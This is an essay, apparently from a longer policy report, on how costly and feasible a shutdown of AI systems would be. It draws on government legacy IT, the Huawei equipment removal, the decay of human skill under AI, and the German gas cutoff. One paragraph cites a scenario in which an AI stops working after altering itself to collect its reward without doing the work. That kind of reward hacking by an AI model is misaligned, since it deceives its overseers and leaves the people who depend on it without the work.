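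The US government has spent years trying to replace computer systems that its own agencies consider obsolete. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reviewed 69 of these systems in *Information Technology* (2025) and identified the 11 most in need of replacement. The 11 were 23 to 60 years old and supported work such as tax processing, health care and national security. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses. The two Treasury systems among them ran partly on COBOL, a language from 1959 that fewer and fewer people know how to maintain.

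Agencies have been slow to modernise their old systems. In 2019 the auditors named ten critical systems, which cost about $337 million a year to run, according to GAO's *Information Technology* (2023). By February 2025 agencies had modernised three. Two more were at least five years from completion, and one had no completion date. Of the 11 systems on the 2025 list, two had no replacement plan and only three had a complete one. The Agriculture Department expects to finish in 2031, when its system will be 47 years old.

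The old software is often hard to disentangle. In 2016 GAO reported that the Social Security Administration used 162 subsystems written in COBOL to decide who was eligible for retirement benefits, and that their complexity was causing cost and schedule problems for one of the replacement projects. The savings from replacing old software also come late. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) covers a federal fund that had put about $1.03 billion into 68 projects by June 2025. Eleven of them had saved $13.5 million in total, while 24 expected to save $1.06 billion eventually. Some of the others never expected to save money. An agency that must pay now for benefits in the next decade has a reason to postpone the replacement.

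These audits are good evidence that organisations can put off replacing an old system for decades even when hardly anyone defends it. They are weaker evidence about emergencies. The auditors deliberately chose the worst cases, and the agencies were not under orders to shut anything down within days. They could keep each old system running until its successor worked.

With Huawei, the government did have a security reason to hurry. The House Intelligence Committee warned in 2012 about network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026). Small and rural telephone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress eventually ordered a programme, known in the industry as "rip and replace", to pay smaller carriers to remove and replace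 the equipment.

Money was the first obstacle. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which runs the programme, approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, or 38% of that, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Congress did not authorise the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024, four years after the original appropriation. Most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish. The FCC gave 26 of them more time, and Neenan (2026), in *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, reported four more extensions in June.

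By mid-June 2026, carriers had certified the work complete on 53 of the 126 main projects. About 35% of the carriers that sent in recent progress reports were having trouble getting replacement equipment. About 15% reported labour shortages, the same share reported weather problems, and 11% had difficulty with permits or site access.

The work sped up once the carriers had full funding and a deadline. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) notes that only 13 projects were complete in the December 2025 report, so carriers finished 40 more in about six months. Much of the earlier delay came from budgets. Even so, no amount of money would have let a rural carrier replace its equipment in a week, and customers kept their telephone service only because the old equipment usually stayed on until the new equipment was ready.

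Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, is hard to replace because almost every connected device uses it and many owners do not know which kind their devices use. A large enough quantum computer could break several of the most common methods. A 2022 White House memorandum set a 2035 target for dealing with most of that risk in federal systems, and the US standards agency NIST published its first replacement methods in 2024.

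The Record reported that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the changeover immediately. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards were unaffected. Both companies brought their own changeover forward to the first half of 2027.

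The expected harm from waiting had grown that week, which increased the benefit of switching, though the engineering was no easier. The time a replacement takes therefore depends partly on how much people will spend to speed it up. Two rich companies with many programmers can hurry much more than a small hospital with a fifteen-year-old scanner. The hospital may have to buy a new scanner or wait for the manufacturer to update the old one. The replacement methods were ready because people had started work on them years before the alarm.

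### Changing AI suppliers

Replacing one AI model with another is usually much easier than any of this. Competing developers accept requests in similar formats, so a company can often switch by changing a few lines of code in the programs that send them. It then has to check that the new model does the job as well as the old one, which takes longer if the company has customised the old model or lets it act on other systems.

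Some firms already split their work between AI suppliers and can shift more of it to any one of them. The American delivery company DoorDash's automatic code reviewer sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI Inquiry Turns Model Selection Into a Governance Test*. In DoorDash's own tests, this combination did better and cost less than the two Anthropic models the company was using at the time.

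DoorDash also gave evidence to the House committees' inquiry into American companies that use Chinese models. It had made substantial use of 25 families of these models, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports DoorDash's estimate that it could stop using most of them almost immediately, but would need up to six months to replace one that was part of a larger system. The company had a reason to play down its dependence to disapproving politicians, but the contrast is plausible. It suggests that switching costs depend more on how a firm has installed a model than on who made it.

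The committees' chairmen fear a repetition of the Huawei affair. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises their warning that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. However, the committees' foreword gives those figures for equipment such as Huawei's. The chairmen write there that replacing AI models "can take months of work", which agrees with DoorDash's estimate. The prediction that removing the models would take years therefore rests mainly on an analogy with hardware that workers had to take down from towers.

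The analogy could still be right for the economy as a whole, because finding the models may take longer than replacing them. The Chinese developers publish the weights, so companies can download a model, adapt it and rename it. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer identified the original. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so their financial records would not have shown that they used the models either. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading public collection over the past year, according to the committees' report, cited in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The chairmen propose that products come with a list of the AI models inside them, which would make a search much quicker,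 but only for products whose makers kept the list honestly.

Low prices may also lead to dependence. Klemperer describes how sellers offer bargains to attract customers, then charge more once leaving has become expensive. The House committees believe Chinese developers are beginning to do this. The developers are losing a lot of money on cheap models, with state support, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a company that has already downloaded a model can usually keep running it, so the developer can charge more only for later versions.

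All these estimates concern one company changing suppliers while everyone else carries on as before. If a government shut down the largest developer's models, millions of customers would turn to its rivals on the same day, and the rivals might not have enough computers to serve them. Similar interfaces would do little to relieve that shortage. They also wouldn't help if the danger came from a training method that every leading developer used, since officials might then want to shut down the rivals' models too.

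### Giving up AI altogether

Competition between suppliers does not help a firm that has to manage without AI. Airbnb, the short-term rental company, uses customised versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, to handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts and write about 250,000 summaries of customer support cases and calls each day. It could move this work to an American model. But if no model were available, it would have to hire a large staff or give a worse service. At illustrative rates of 100 exchanges per shift and five minutes per summary, doing all the work by hand would take about 800 people a day for the exchanges and another 2,600 for the summaries. Airbnb could avoid most of that labour by doing without summaries and letting guests wait longer.

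The same is true of the insurer. Changing to a rival model costs it $6 million once. Suppose that without AI it would need 200 more claims handlers at $60,000 a year each, but would save $2 million a year in AI fees. A shutdown would then cost it $10 million a year, or about $38 million over five years at the same discount rate. It would also have to find and train the 200 people, which becomes harder as former claims handlers retire or forget how to do the work.

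Most economists would not count the whole $10 million as a switching cost. Much of it is the value the insurer loses by giving up a useful product when it has no equally good replacement. The distinction affects what policy can achieve. Klemperer recommends that governments cautiously favour making rival products compatible, which for AI would reduce the cost of leaving any one supplier. Compatibility would not change the value of AI, and it could even increase dependence on AI, because firms have less reason to hesitate over adopting it if they know they can change suppliers later.

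DoorDash's estimates of six months to replace one model and almost no time to replace most of the others therefore apply only to a shutdown that leaves good alternatives running. A firm that can drop any particular model within a day may still be unable to operate without any models.

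## How the human fallback decays

A firm that loses all its AI models has to fall back mostly on people who can do the work themselves. This fallback is usually strongest when the firm first installs the AI, because the staff were doing the work by hand until then. It then weakens, and hardly anyone notices while the AI keeps running.

Practice declines first. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers twice, and in the second round 82% said they were spending less time writing code. Reviewing code was the only task that did not take less time on average. Reviewing maintains some skills, but AI can produce more work than anyone can check properly. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) calls a developer who still approves the work but can no longer follow it a "hollow orchestrator".

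Experts then retire or change jobs, and the firm has little reason to replace them. If it also stops hiring beginners, it will have fewer experts in ten years. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites payroll data showing that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. ChatGPT was released at the start of that period, but the timing alone does not prove that AI caused the fall.

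Manual procedures also lapse. The instructions describe screens that no longer exist, and the firm stops paying for the old software. Meanwhile, the volume of work grows because AI makes each case cheaper to handle.

A firm can therefore still have a written fallback plan, with named people and procedures, long after the fallback has stopped working. A working fallback can handle enough of today's volume, starting on the day the AI stops. An inspector can't tell from the manual whether the firm has one.

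### A claims office on its first day without AI

Suppose an insurance office has 100 people who each process 10 claims a day, or 1,000 in total. It brings in AI and cuts its staff to 20, who deal with the difficult cases. Cheaper processing attracts customers, and volume doubles to 2,000 claims a day. If the AI then stops, those 20 people have all 2,000 claims a day to process.

If the 20 people can still work at the old speed, they will process 200 claims, which is 10% of that day's volume. The general formula is:

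share of volume handled = share of staff kept × share of speed kept ÷ growth in volume

With 20% of the staff left, working at full speed on twice as many claims, the office could handle 0.2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.1, or 10%, of the claims. If the staff had also become 20% slower through lack of practice, the share would drop only to 8%. The staff cuts and the extra volume reduce the share far more than the lost skill does. Even if the office had kept all 100 people at full speed, it could handle only half the claims.

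The backlog grows by 1,800 claims a day and reaches 36,000 after four working weeks. If the office then turns the AI back on and it processes 2,400 claims a day, clearing the backlog will take another 90 working days.

Processing 200 claims a day might still prevent the worst harm if the staff first handle claims from families whose houses have burned down and leave cracked phones for later. But they would have to find those families among 2,000 new claims. At a minute per claim, sorting would occupy about four of the 20 people all day.

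### Doctors and pilots

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

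This was an observational study with no control group, so something other than AI could explain the fall. The clinics were much busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations in all, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which could partly be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. A later review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss.

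A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill at finding polyps. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after they gave it up. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment for differences between patients. However, the doctors gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

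The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, a hospital would do worst in the first days of a shutdown and then improve as its doctors got used to searching without help.

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. According to Werfelman's *Use It or Lose It* (2015), their hand-flying and instrument scanning held up well, even among those who said they rarely practised. The pilots did worse on mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. The sample was small, though an expert quoted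 by Inside Science thought it reasonable because simulator studies are so expensive.

*Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010) was less reassuring about hand-flying, finding that airline pilots' basic instrument flying fell below the standard for an airline transport licence. Most of them had presumably met that standard once, which suggests that their skills had declined. The weakness in mental tasks is more worrying for office work, which is almost entirely mental. Claims handlers also lack the regular simulator checks that pilots have.

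### Skills that people never learn

Experiments with programmers and students have mostly measured how much people learn while using AI, not how much experts forget. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave a random half an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. They were not significantly faster. The tasks took at most 35 minutes and involved only one library, so the trial provides little evidence about effects over a career. But it suggests how a firm could end up with staff who have never been able to do the work alone.

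*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people lost their AI assistant without warning, as they might in a shutdown. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems with or without AI, then three more without it. Those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three, and the others solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems. However, the researchers had excluded people who did badly in the first stage, and weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying its answers. A second experiment removed this flaw, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had asked the AI only for hints or clarification did about as well as those without it, though they had chosen how to use it.

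Other trials found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI did better on a test taken without it, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews this research and concludes that it does not support claims that AI either helps or harms the skills of whole populations. The effects seem to depend on how much of the thinking people still do themselves. In one trial in the review, high-school students who practised mathematics with a chatbot later scored 17% lower in an exam than students who had practised without it. The researchers detected no harm in another group, which used a version that gave hints instead of answers.

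### A model of collapsing skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical model in which improvements in AI can make human skill collapse. Human skill, H, and the share of work that people delegate to AI, D, both run from 0 to 1. The AI's ability, K, stays fixed. Skill changes over time according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part of the equation is learning. People learn at a rate α, but only from the share of the work they still do, 1 − D. The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets them learn from scratch. The second part is forgetting, at a rate β, which speeds up as they delegate more. Delegation changes according to

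dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are. The parameter γ sets how fast this happens, and δ adds pressure to copy everyone else. The two equations form a loop in which delegating reduces practice, less practice lowers skill, and lower skill makes delegating more attractive.

Park and colleagues simulated 100 people following these rules with some random variation. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when K was 0.85 and to 0.16 when K was 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other settings. They also estimated K for real AI models by comparing the models' test scores with those of human experts. By that measure, GPT-4 had a K of 0.86 in 2023, just above the 0.85 threshold, and later models had 0.94 or more.

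The result depends on strong assumptions. The simulation lets AI take over 70% of tasks, and newcomers start with the average skill of the people already there, so schooling does not restore lost skill. Park and colleagues also tried giving newcomers a fixed level of skill, which slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The threshold comes from the random variation. In the equations without that variation, a society with full skill and no delegation remains stable until K reaches 1.

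Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not show that such a threshold exists. Even their forgetting rates, which they say the evidence supports, are shaky. For doctors, they turned the Polish result into a loss of 2% a week. Their formula leaves out continuing practice, although the doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI in the second period. At 2% a week, the detection rate would fall from 28.4% to about 10% within a year, but three months of data cannot show whether that would happen. For students, they used the 17% gap between two groups in the mathematics exam, which may show that one group learned less, not that anyone forgot anything. For pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate on one set of tasks as a 38% loss of skill.

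The paper also fits its model to 102 national results from an international mathematics test in 15 countries. The fit is close, but the model uses internet access as the measure of delegation, and the results end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The paper acknowledges that this cannot establish a cause.

The paper's equation implies that people can recover from any loss of skill once the AI is gone, so the paper overstates the loss when it calls it irreversible. If the AI disappears and people do all the work themselves, D is zero and skill grows again. Starting from no skill, people reach half of full skill after about 4.6/α units of time, only about twice as long as it takes from a tenth of full skill. Recovery could still be very slow if α is small.

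In the model, regular practice raised people's skill but left it low. When they had to do 20% of tasks without AI, their skill was 0.31 instead of 0.16, which is 92% higher but still less than a third of the maximum.

### Relearning the work

On the optimistic view, people can relearn old skills and the old tools are still there. The Norwegian trial and the pilots' hand-flying give this view some support. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating work to AI causes permanent loss only if people no longer have a realistic way to restore what they gave up. The claims office would still have its computers and customer files, and some of the 80 people who left might come back. If 40 of them returned and worked at their old speed, the office could process 600 claims a day, or 30% of its volume.

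These are good reasons to doubt that the loss would be permanent, but they apply less to the first few months. To handle every claim by hand, the office would need 200 people, 180 more than it has. If it could hire and train them in 60 working days while the original 20 worked normally, 108,000 claims would be waiting by the end, equal to 54 days of new ones. The office would also be competing for staff with every other insurer that had lost its AI. An official deciding whether to order a shutdown would have to weigh those months, even if she were sure that people would eventually cope.

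The claims office could at least train recruits on the computers it already had, but in the most extreme case people would have no usable machines either. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) describes a fully automated economy in which AI has replaced human-made machines with robot factories and specialised computers that people cannot run or maintain. If the AI then stopped, people would have to rebuild with their own labour, perhaps from a primitive level of technology and amid violent conflict. The paper leaves open whether this would threaten humanity's survival and gives no probability for it. In its scenario the AI stops of its own accord, for example because it has altered itself to collect its reward without doing the work, but a deliberate shutdown would leave people with the same unusable machines.

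## Why shutdowns often cost less than predicted

An insurance office that loses its AI might limit its backlog by paying small claims without checking them, borrowing staff from other departments, or raising its prices to slow the flow of new customers. Forecasts of a stoppage often leave out such improvisations because few people look for them until they have to. Germany had lost its Russian gas by September 2022, but it avoided the economic ruin that many of its politicians and business leaders had expected that year.

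### The German gas debate

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germany was buying about 55% of its natural gas from Russia. The gas came by pipeline, and Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. The government had formal leverage, since it could stop buying and deprive Russia of money for the war. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted to destroy their entire economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz warned that "entire branches of industry would have to shut down", according to *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

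Less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast that losing all Russian energy would reduce Germany's gross domestic product (GDP) by 0.5% to 3% in the short run, compared with the 4.5% fall in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that it was irresponsible to rely on mathematical models that didn't really work, and Germany went on buying Russian gas.

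### How substitution shrinks a loss

The forecast depended on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily producers can use other things in place of an input that has become scarce. If σ is zero, they can't do it at all. Moll, Schularick and Zachmann (2023), in *The Power of Substitution*, illustrate its importance with a simple formula for the output of a whole economy, Y, which uses gas, G, and everything else, X. With each quantity written as a fraction of its normal level, the formula is

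Y = [αG^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the share of national spending that goes on gas, about 1% in Germany. Suppose the gas supply falls by 20% and nothing else changes. If σ is zero, output also falls by 20%, because a fifth of the country's workers and machines are idle without gas. If σ is only 0.05, output falls by 2.7%. Users who can easily manage with less gas give it up first, and the rest can afford to pay much more for it because it is a small part of their costs.

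The loss also depends on the size of the cut. With the same α and a σ of 0.05, halving the gas supply would reduce output by about 36%, and removing all of it would stop production. The formula assumes that all other workers and machines stay busy. The economist James Hamilton, commenting on Moll and colleagues, objects that this rules out a recession by assumption.

An economy can usually find substitutes more easily than a single factory can. A glassworks may be unable to melt glass with less gas, but its customers can buy glass from abroad. Managers who said in 2022 that they could not do without gas may have been right about their own furnaces but overestimated the damage that losing it would do to the German economy.

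Adapting also gets easier with time. One German firm converted a glass furnace from gas to oil, which nobody could do overnight. Economists call this tendency for people to respond more over time the Le Chatelier principle. Germans also use about three times as much gas in winter as in summer, so Bachmann and colleagues advised starting any embargo as soon as possible to give firms and households the summer to adjust.

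Many people feared a chain of failures, in which a lack of gas would stop glass production, then the production of bottles, then the supply of medicines. To test this, the forecasters used a model of trade between 30 industries in 40 countries. They also derived a short formula for rough estimates:

change in national spending ≈ s × Δlog m + ½ × Δs × Δlog m

In this formula, m is the quantity of gas imported and s is the share of national spending that pays for it. The formula needs no separate figure for σ, because users who cannot replace gas will bid up its price, which raises s. For a 30% fall in imports, Δlog m is about −0.36. If s rises from 1.2% to 4.8%, the first term is −0.4% and the second is −0.6%, a total loss of about 1%. The largest loss in the full model was 2.3%, which the forecasters rounded up to 3% to allow for effects they had left out, such as people spending less in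 shops because their heating bills had risen.

### What happened when the gas stopped

Russia began cutting deliveries through its main pipeline to Germany in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. Explosions wrecked the pipeline in September. According to Moll and colleagues, the gas that Germany lost between July 2022 and March 2023 equaled 41% of its usual consumption. Additional gas from other countries, about half of it from Norway, equaled 33% of usual consumption. Germans also used 20% less gas, which left enough to put more into storage.

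Industry cut its gas use by 26% and households cut theirs by 17%. At its main German site, BASF made much less ammonia, which takes a lot of gas to produce, and brought it in from its plants abroad and other suppliers. By July 2022 it was telling investors that the site could keep running on half its usual gas. Output fell by almost 20% in the industries that use the most energy but only slightly in others, so the feared chain of failures did not occur. GDP shrank by 0.4% in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Hassan (2023) concludes in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* that the loss of gas may have been a major shock for BASF but not for the economy as a whole.

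He also credits German government policy, which helped people pay their bills without holding down the price of gas. When the price jumped from 5 to 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the annual bill for a household that normally used 10,000 kilowatt-hours would have risen from €500 to €2,500. The government paid the difference between 25 and 12 cents on 80% of the household's past consumption, which came to €1,040. Since the payment did not depend on current use, the household still saved 25 cents for every kilowatt-hour it went without.

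Moll and colleagues calculate that Germany could have got through the winter without the Russian gas it stored over the previous summer, contrary to a common objection. Germany imported about 100 terawatt-hours of Russian gas after the end of March 2022 and had about 160 left in storage when the winter ended. Without those imports it would still have had about 60, or a quarter of its storage capacity. They also attribute less than 13% of the fall in gas use in 2022 to mild temperatures.

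Hamilton thinks the most important reason for the mild outcome in Germany was that the country did not have to adjust alone. Germany passed on much less gas to its neighbours, who also cut their consumption. European buyers outbid customers elsewhere for shiploads of liquefied gas, so part of the cost must have fallen on the countries that would otherwise have received that gas.

### The dispute over the final cost

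Moll and Schularick had helped write the forecast that they later judged a success. Krebs and Weber (2025), in *The Green Transformation and the Costs of Market Fundamentalism*, reach a much more negative verdict, and Krebs had written one of the most pessimistic forecasts. They point out that even flat GDP can be well below where it would have been, because Germany had been expecting a strong recovery from the pandemic. They estimate a one-year output loss of 4.1% relative to forecasts from before the worst of the crisis, compared with 2.5% for the pandemic and 5.8% for the 2008 financial crisis. Wages after inflation fell by 4% in 2022, the largest drop in records going back to 1950.

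They are right to compare GDP with what it would otherwise have been, but their 4.1% figure covers everything that followed the invasion, including higher interest rates and general uncertainty. One note in the paper defines it as the gap at the end of the year, and another as the sum of four quarterly gaps. On either reading, the average loss over the year was probably below 3%, which is within the range Bachmann and colleagues forecast.

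Krebs and Weber also show that Germany's net gas imports rose by 0.7% in 2022 as a whole. The government kept buying from Russia while it could and paid almost any price for gas from elsewhere. Germans therefore suffered more from very high gas prices than from a physical shortage, so the case is weaker evidence about what happens when people can't get something at any price.

Some of the damage lasted. In March 2026, output in the energy-intensive industries was still 15.2% below its February 2022 level, according to official figures in osna.fm's *High Energy Prices Drive Major Production Slump in German Heavy Industry*. *Part of Industrial Base Lost Due to Energy Crisis*, from the German economic research institute ZEW, calls the lost production potentially permanent. Even so, Germany did not come close to the collapse that business leaders had predicted. Its government had given up a means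 of pressure partly because it believed that using it would cost several times what it probably would have.

### Who gains from a wrong forecast

The German government relied mainly on the energy and chemical companies for advice about a cutoff. These companies knew their own plants best, but they had also bet heavily on cheap Russian gas. Trade unions supported the companies because they worried about their members' jobs. Moll and colleagues list studies financed by business and union groups that predicted losses of 6% to 12% or more. Most of the academic economists who answered a survey in April 2022 expected losses of no more than about 5%.

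A high estimate can be honest. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, had no obvious interest in exaggerating and still allowed for a loss of 5.1%. A trade union federation paid for Krebs's 2022 forecast, but it was also more careful than its 12% headline figure suggests. In *Economic consequences of a sudden stop of energy imports*, he put the loss at 3.2% to 8%, plus another 2% to 4% if people cut their spending. The 12% is the sum of the two highest figures. He also estimated a loss of 1.2% to 3%, before any fall in spending, if Germany could easily replace the Russian gas. Germany did replace most of it.

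Extreme estimates can influence a decision even if nobody fully believes them. Jörg Kukies, the chancellor's economic adviser, said that nobody would ever know whether the loss would be 2% or 10%. Moll and colleagues argue that this apparent uncertainty let politicians ignore the economists and trust the company bosses. That is plausible, but Moll and colleagues were on the losing side of the argument, so they have a reason to see it that way.

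People who want a stoppage have the opposite incentive. Moll and colleagues think Western countries should have imposed sanctions sooner, and a low estimate helps that case. In a dispute over AI, a low estimate would help campaigners for a shutdown, while a high one would help the developer and its heaviest users. A company's interest can also change. A developer seeking approval for a new model might promise that withdrawing it would be painless, then emphasize how many hospitals rely on it when officials propose withdrawing it.

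Hassan suggests listening to what executives tell investors on regular calls, where they discuss the main threats to their business. Investors want to hear that the company will survive, so executives have less reason to exaggerate these threats on the calls than when talking to a minister, and may well understate them.

### Large costs that governments accepted quickly

The German case shows that a country could bear a cost its government had refused to risk, but Russia made the final decision, so the case does not show that officials will choose to bear such a cost. Other governments have stopped very expensive activities on purpose, sometimes within minutes.

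On the morning of 11 September 2001, after hijackers had flown airliners into the World Trade Center, the national operations manager for US air traffic ordered all civilian aircraft over the country, about 4,500 of them, to land at the nearest suitable airport. It was his first day in the job, and he had no estimate of what the order would cost. Airlines began flying again two days later. Within two weeks Congress had approved up to $15 billion in grants and loan guarantees to keep them in business.

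The Covid lockdowns lasted far longer and affected almost everybody. In spring 2020, governments closed schools, shops and borders within a few weeks of one another. American unemployment rose from about 3.5% in February to nearly 15% in April. Lockdown orders caused only part of this rise, because many people had already begun staying at home. Governments eased the losses by replacing some wages, and many office workers could keep working from home. Some of the harm, such as children's missed schooling, became clear only later.

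### Japan's reactors

Japan got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power until March 2011, when a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The government ordered urgent shutdowns of reactors in areas at high risk of earthquakes, and the others stopped over the following months. By May 2012 none was running. Power companies replaced much of the lost electricity by burning more gas, oil and coal, often at old plants they still owned.

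The government also asked people to use less electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) describes summer campaigns with regional savings targets, including 15% for the Tokyo area in 2011. Officials asked households to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C and to use fans instead if they could. The campaigns were voluntary, but in the first summer the average air conditioner setting in Tokyo and the neighbouring Tohoku region rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C.

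Japan maintained its electricity supply without its reactors, but some people appear to have died because they cut their electricity use. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that people used less electricity when prices rose, because fossil fuels cost more than nuclear power, and that more people died in very cold weather as a result. In a related brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) extrapolated this result to the whole country and concluded that higher prices had probably killed more people within four years than the Fukushima accident, to which they attributed an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation.

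He and Tanaka dispute the emphasis on prices, which rose by 5% to 6% a year and by their estimate explain only 10% to 30% of the fall in electricity use. They attribute most of the rest to appeals, information and social pressure. They compared regions with different savings targets and found that the extra deaths came mainly in hot weather, as people used less air conditioning. They estimate almost 7,710 early deaths a year, while Neidell and colleagues found that prices had no effect on deaths from heat. Both findings could be right, since high prices might discourage heating in winter and the campaigns might discourage cooling in summer. The evidence that saving electricity caused deaths is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular death toll.

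The comparison with the accident is also a poor guide to whether Japan should have closed its reactors, because closing them could reduce the risk of another accident, and neither count of deaths measures that benefit. Better policy might have prevented many of the deaths without restarting any reactors, for example by helping old people pay for heating and telling them to ignore the advice about air conditioning.

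Japan's experience weakens the reassuring lesson of the German case. Using less of something is a form of substitution, and it can do harm that hardly anyone notices. If He and Tanaka are right, the campaigns raised Japan's annual deaths by only about 0.6%, too small an increase for any single hospital to notice. An AI shutdown could likewise seem to go smoothly while doctors missed a few more tumours than before.

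### What an AI shutdown would have in common with these cases

In the three cases where governments acted, people could see the danger on television, in footage of the burning towers, the crowded hospital wards and the explosions at Fukushima. A disaster caused by an AI system might provoke an equally quick response, but worrying test results that experts disagreed about probably would not. Even a visible danger may not be enough if it mainly threatens someone else. The German government kept buying Russian gas even though Germans could watch the war in Ukraine every evening.

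It also helped that somebody clearly had the authority to act. American air traffic managers could give instructions to every airliner over the country. An AI developer has similar control over the models on its own servers, but nobody controls every copy of a model that anyone can download. The Covid shutdowns suggest that authority can be somewhat divided. In the United States, state governors made most of the decisions, and the country still closed down within weeks.

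People already knew how to use the fallbacks in these cases. Pilots knew how to land at an unplanned airport, and Japanese engineers knew how to run a gas-fired power station. If one AI model were withdrawn, its users could turn to others, much as Germany turned to Norway for gas, but a shutdown of every advanced model would leave them only a weakened human fallback. Germany also cut its gas use by only a fifth. In the formula for the German economy, losses grow steeply as cuts get larger, so the mild outcome there is weak evidence of how much harm losing AI altogether would do.

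Substitution also takes time, and a shutdown might give users very little. An embargo on Russian gas in April would have left Germans about six months to prepare for winter, whereas a hospital that lost its AI would have patients waiting within an hour.

Finally, most people expected the shutdowns to be short. American airspace did reopen within days. Many lockdowns that were meant to last weeks lasted months, and some of Japan's reactors have never restarted, but expecting a short shutdown made it easier to begin. Officials could also present an AI shutdown as temporary, as Italy did when it blocked ChatGPT in 2023, provided they had some idea how to fix the fault.

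Promising that a shutdown will be short discourages people from adapting to it. A firm that expects its AI back next week will not train clerks to do the work, just as a factory that expects cheap gas by summer will not convert its furnace. Bachmann and colleagues therefore advised the German government to commit to high gas prices for an extended period, so that people would start adapting at once. An official who announced a short pause in AI would meet less resistance at first, but if the pause lasted longer than announced, users would have lost weeks they could have spent preparing.

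## How much evidence a costly shutdown requires

An official who knows roughly what a shutdown would cost must still decide whether the danger justifies it, and she will rarely be certain that an AI system is about to cause a catastrophe. A faint suspicion would justify a shutdown that cost nothing, but she would want much stronger grounds before causing a recession. The shutdown threshold is the probability of catastrophe above which a shutdown is worth its cost.

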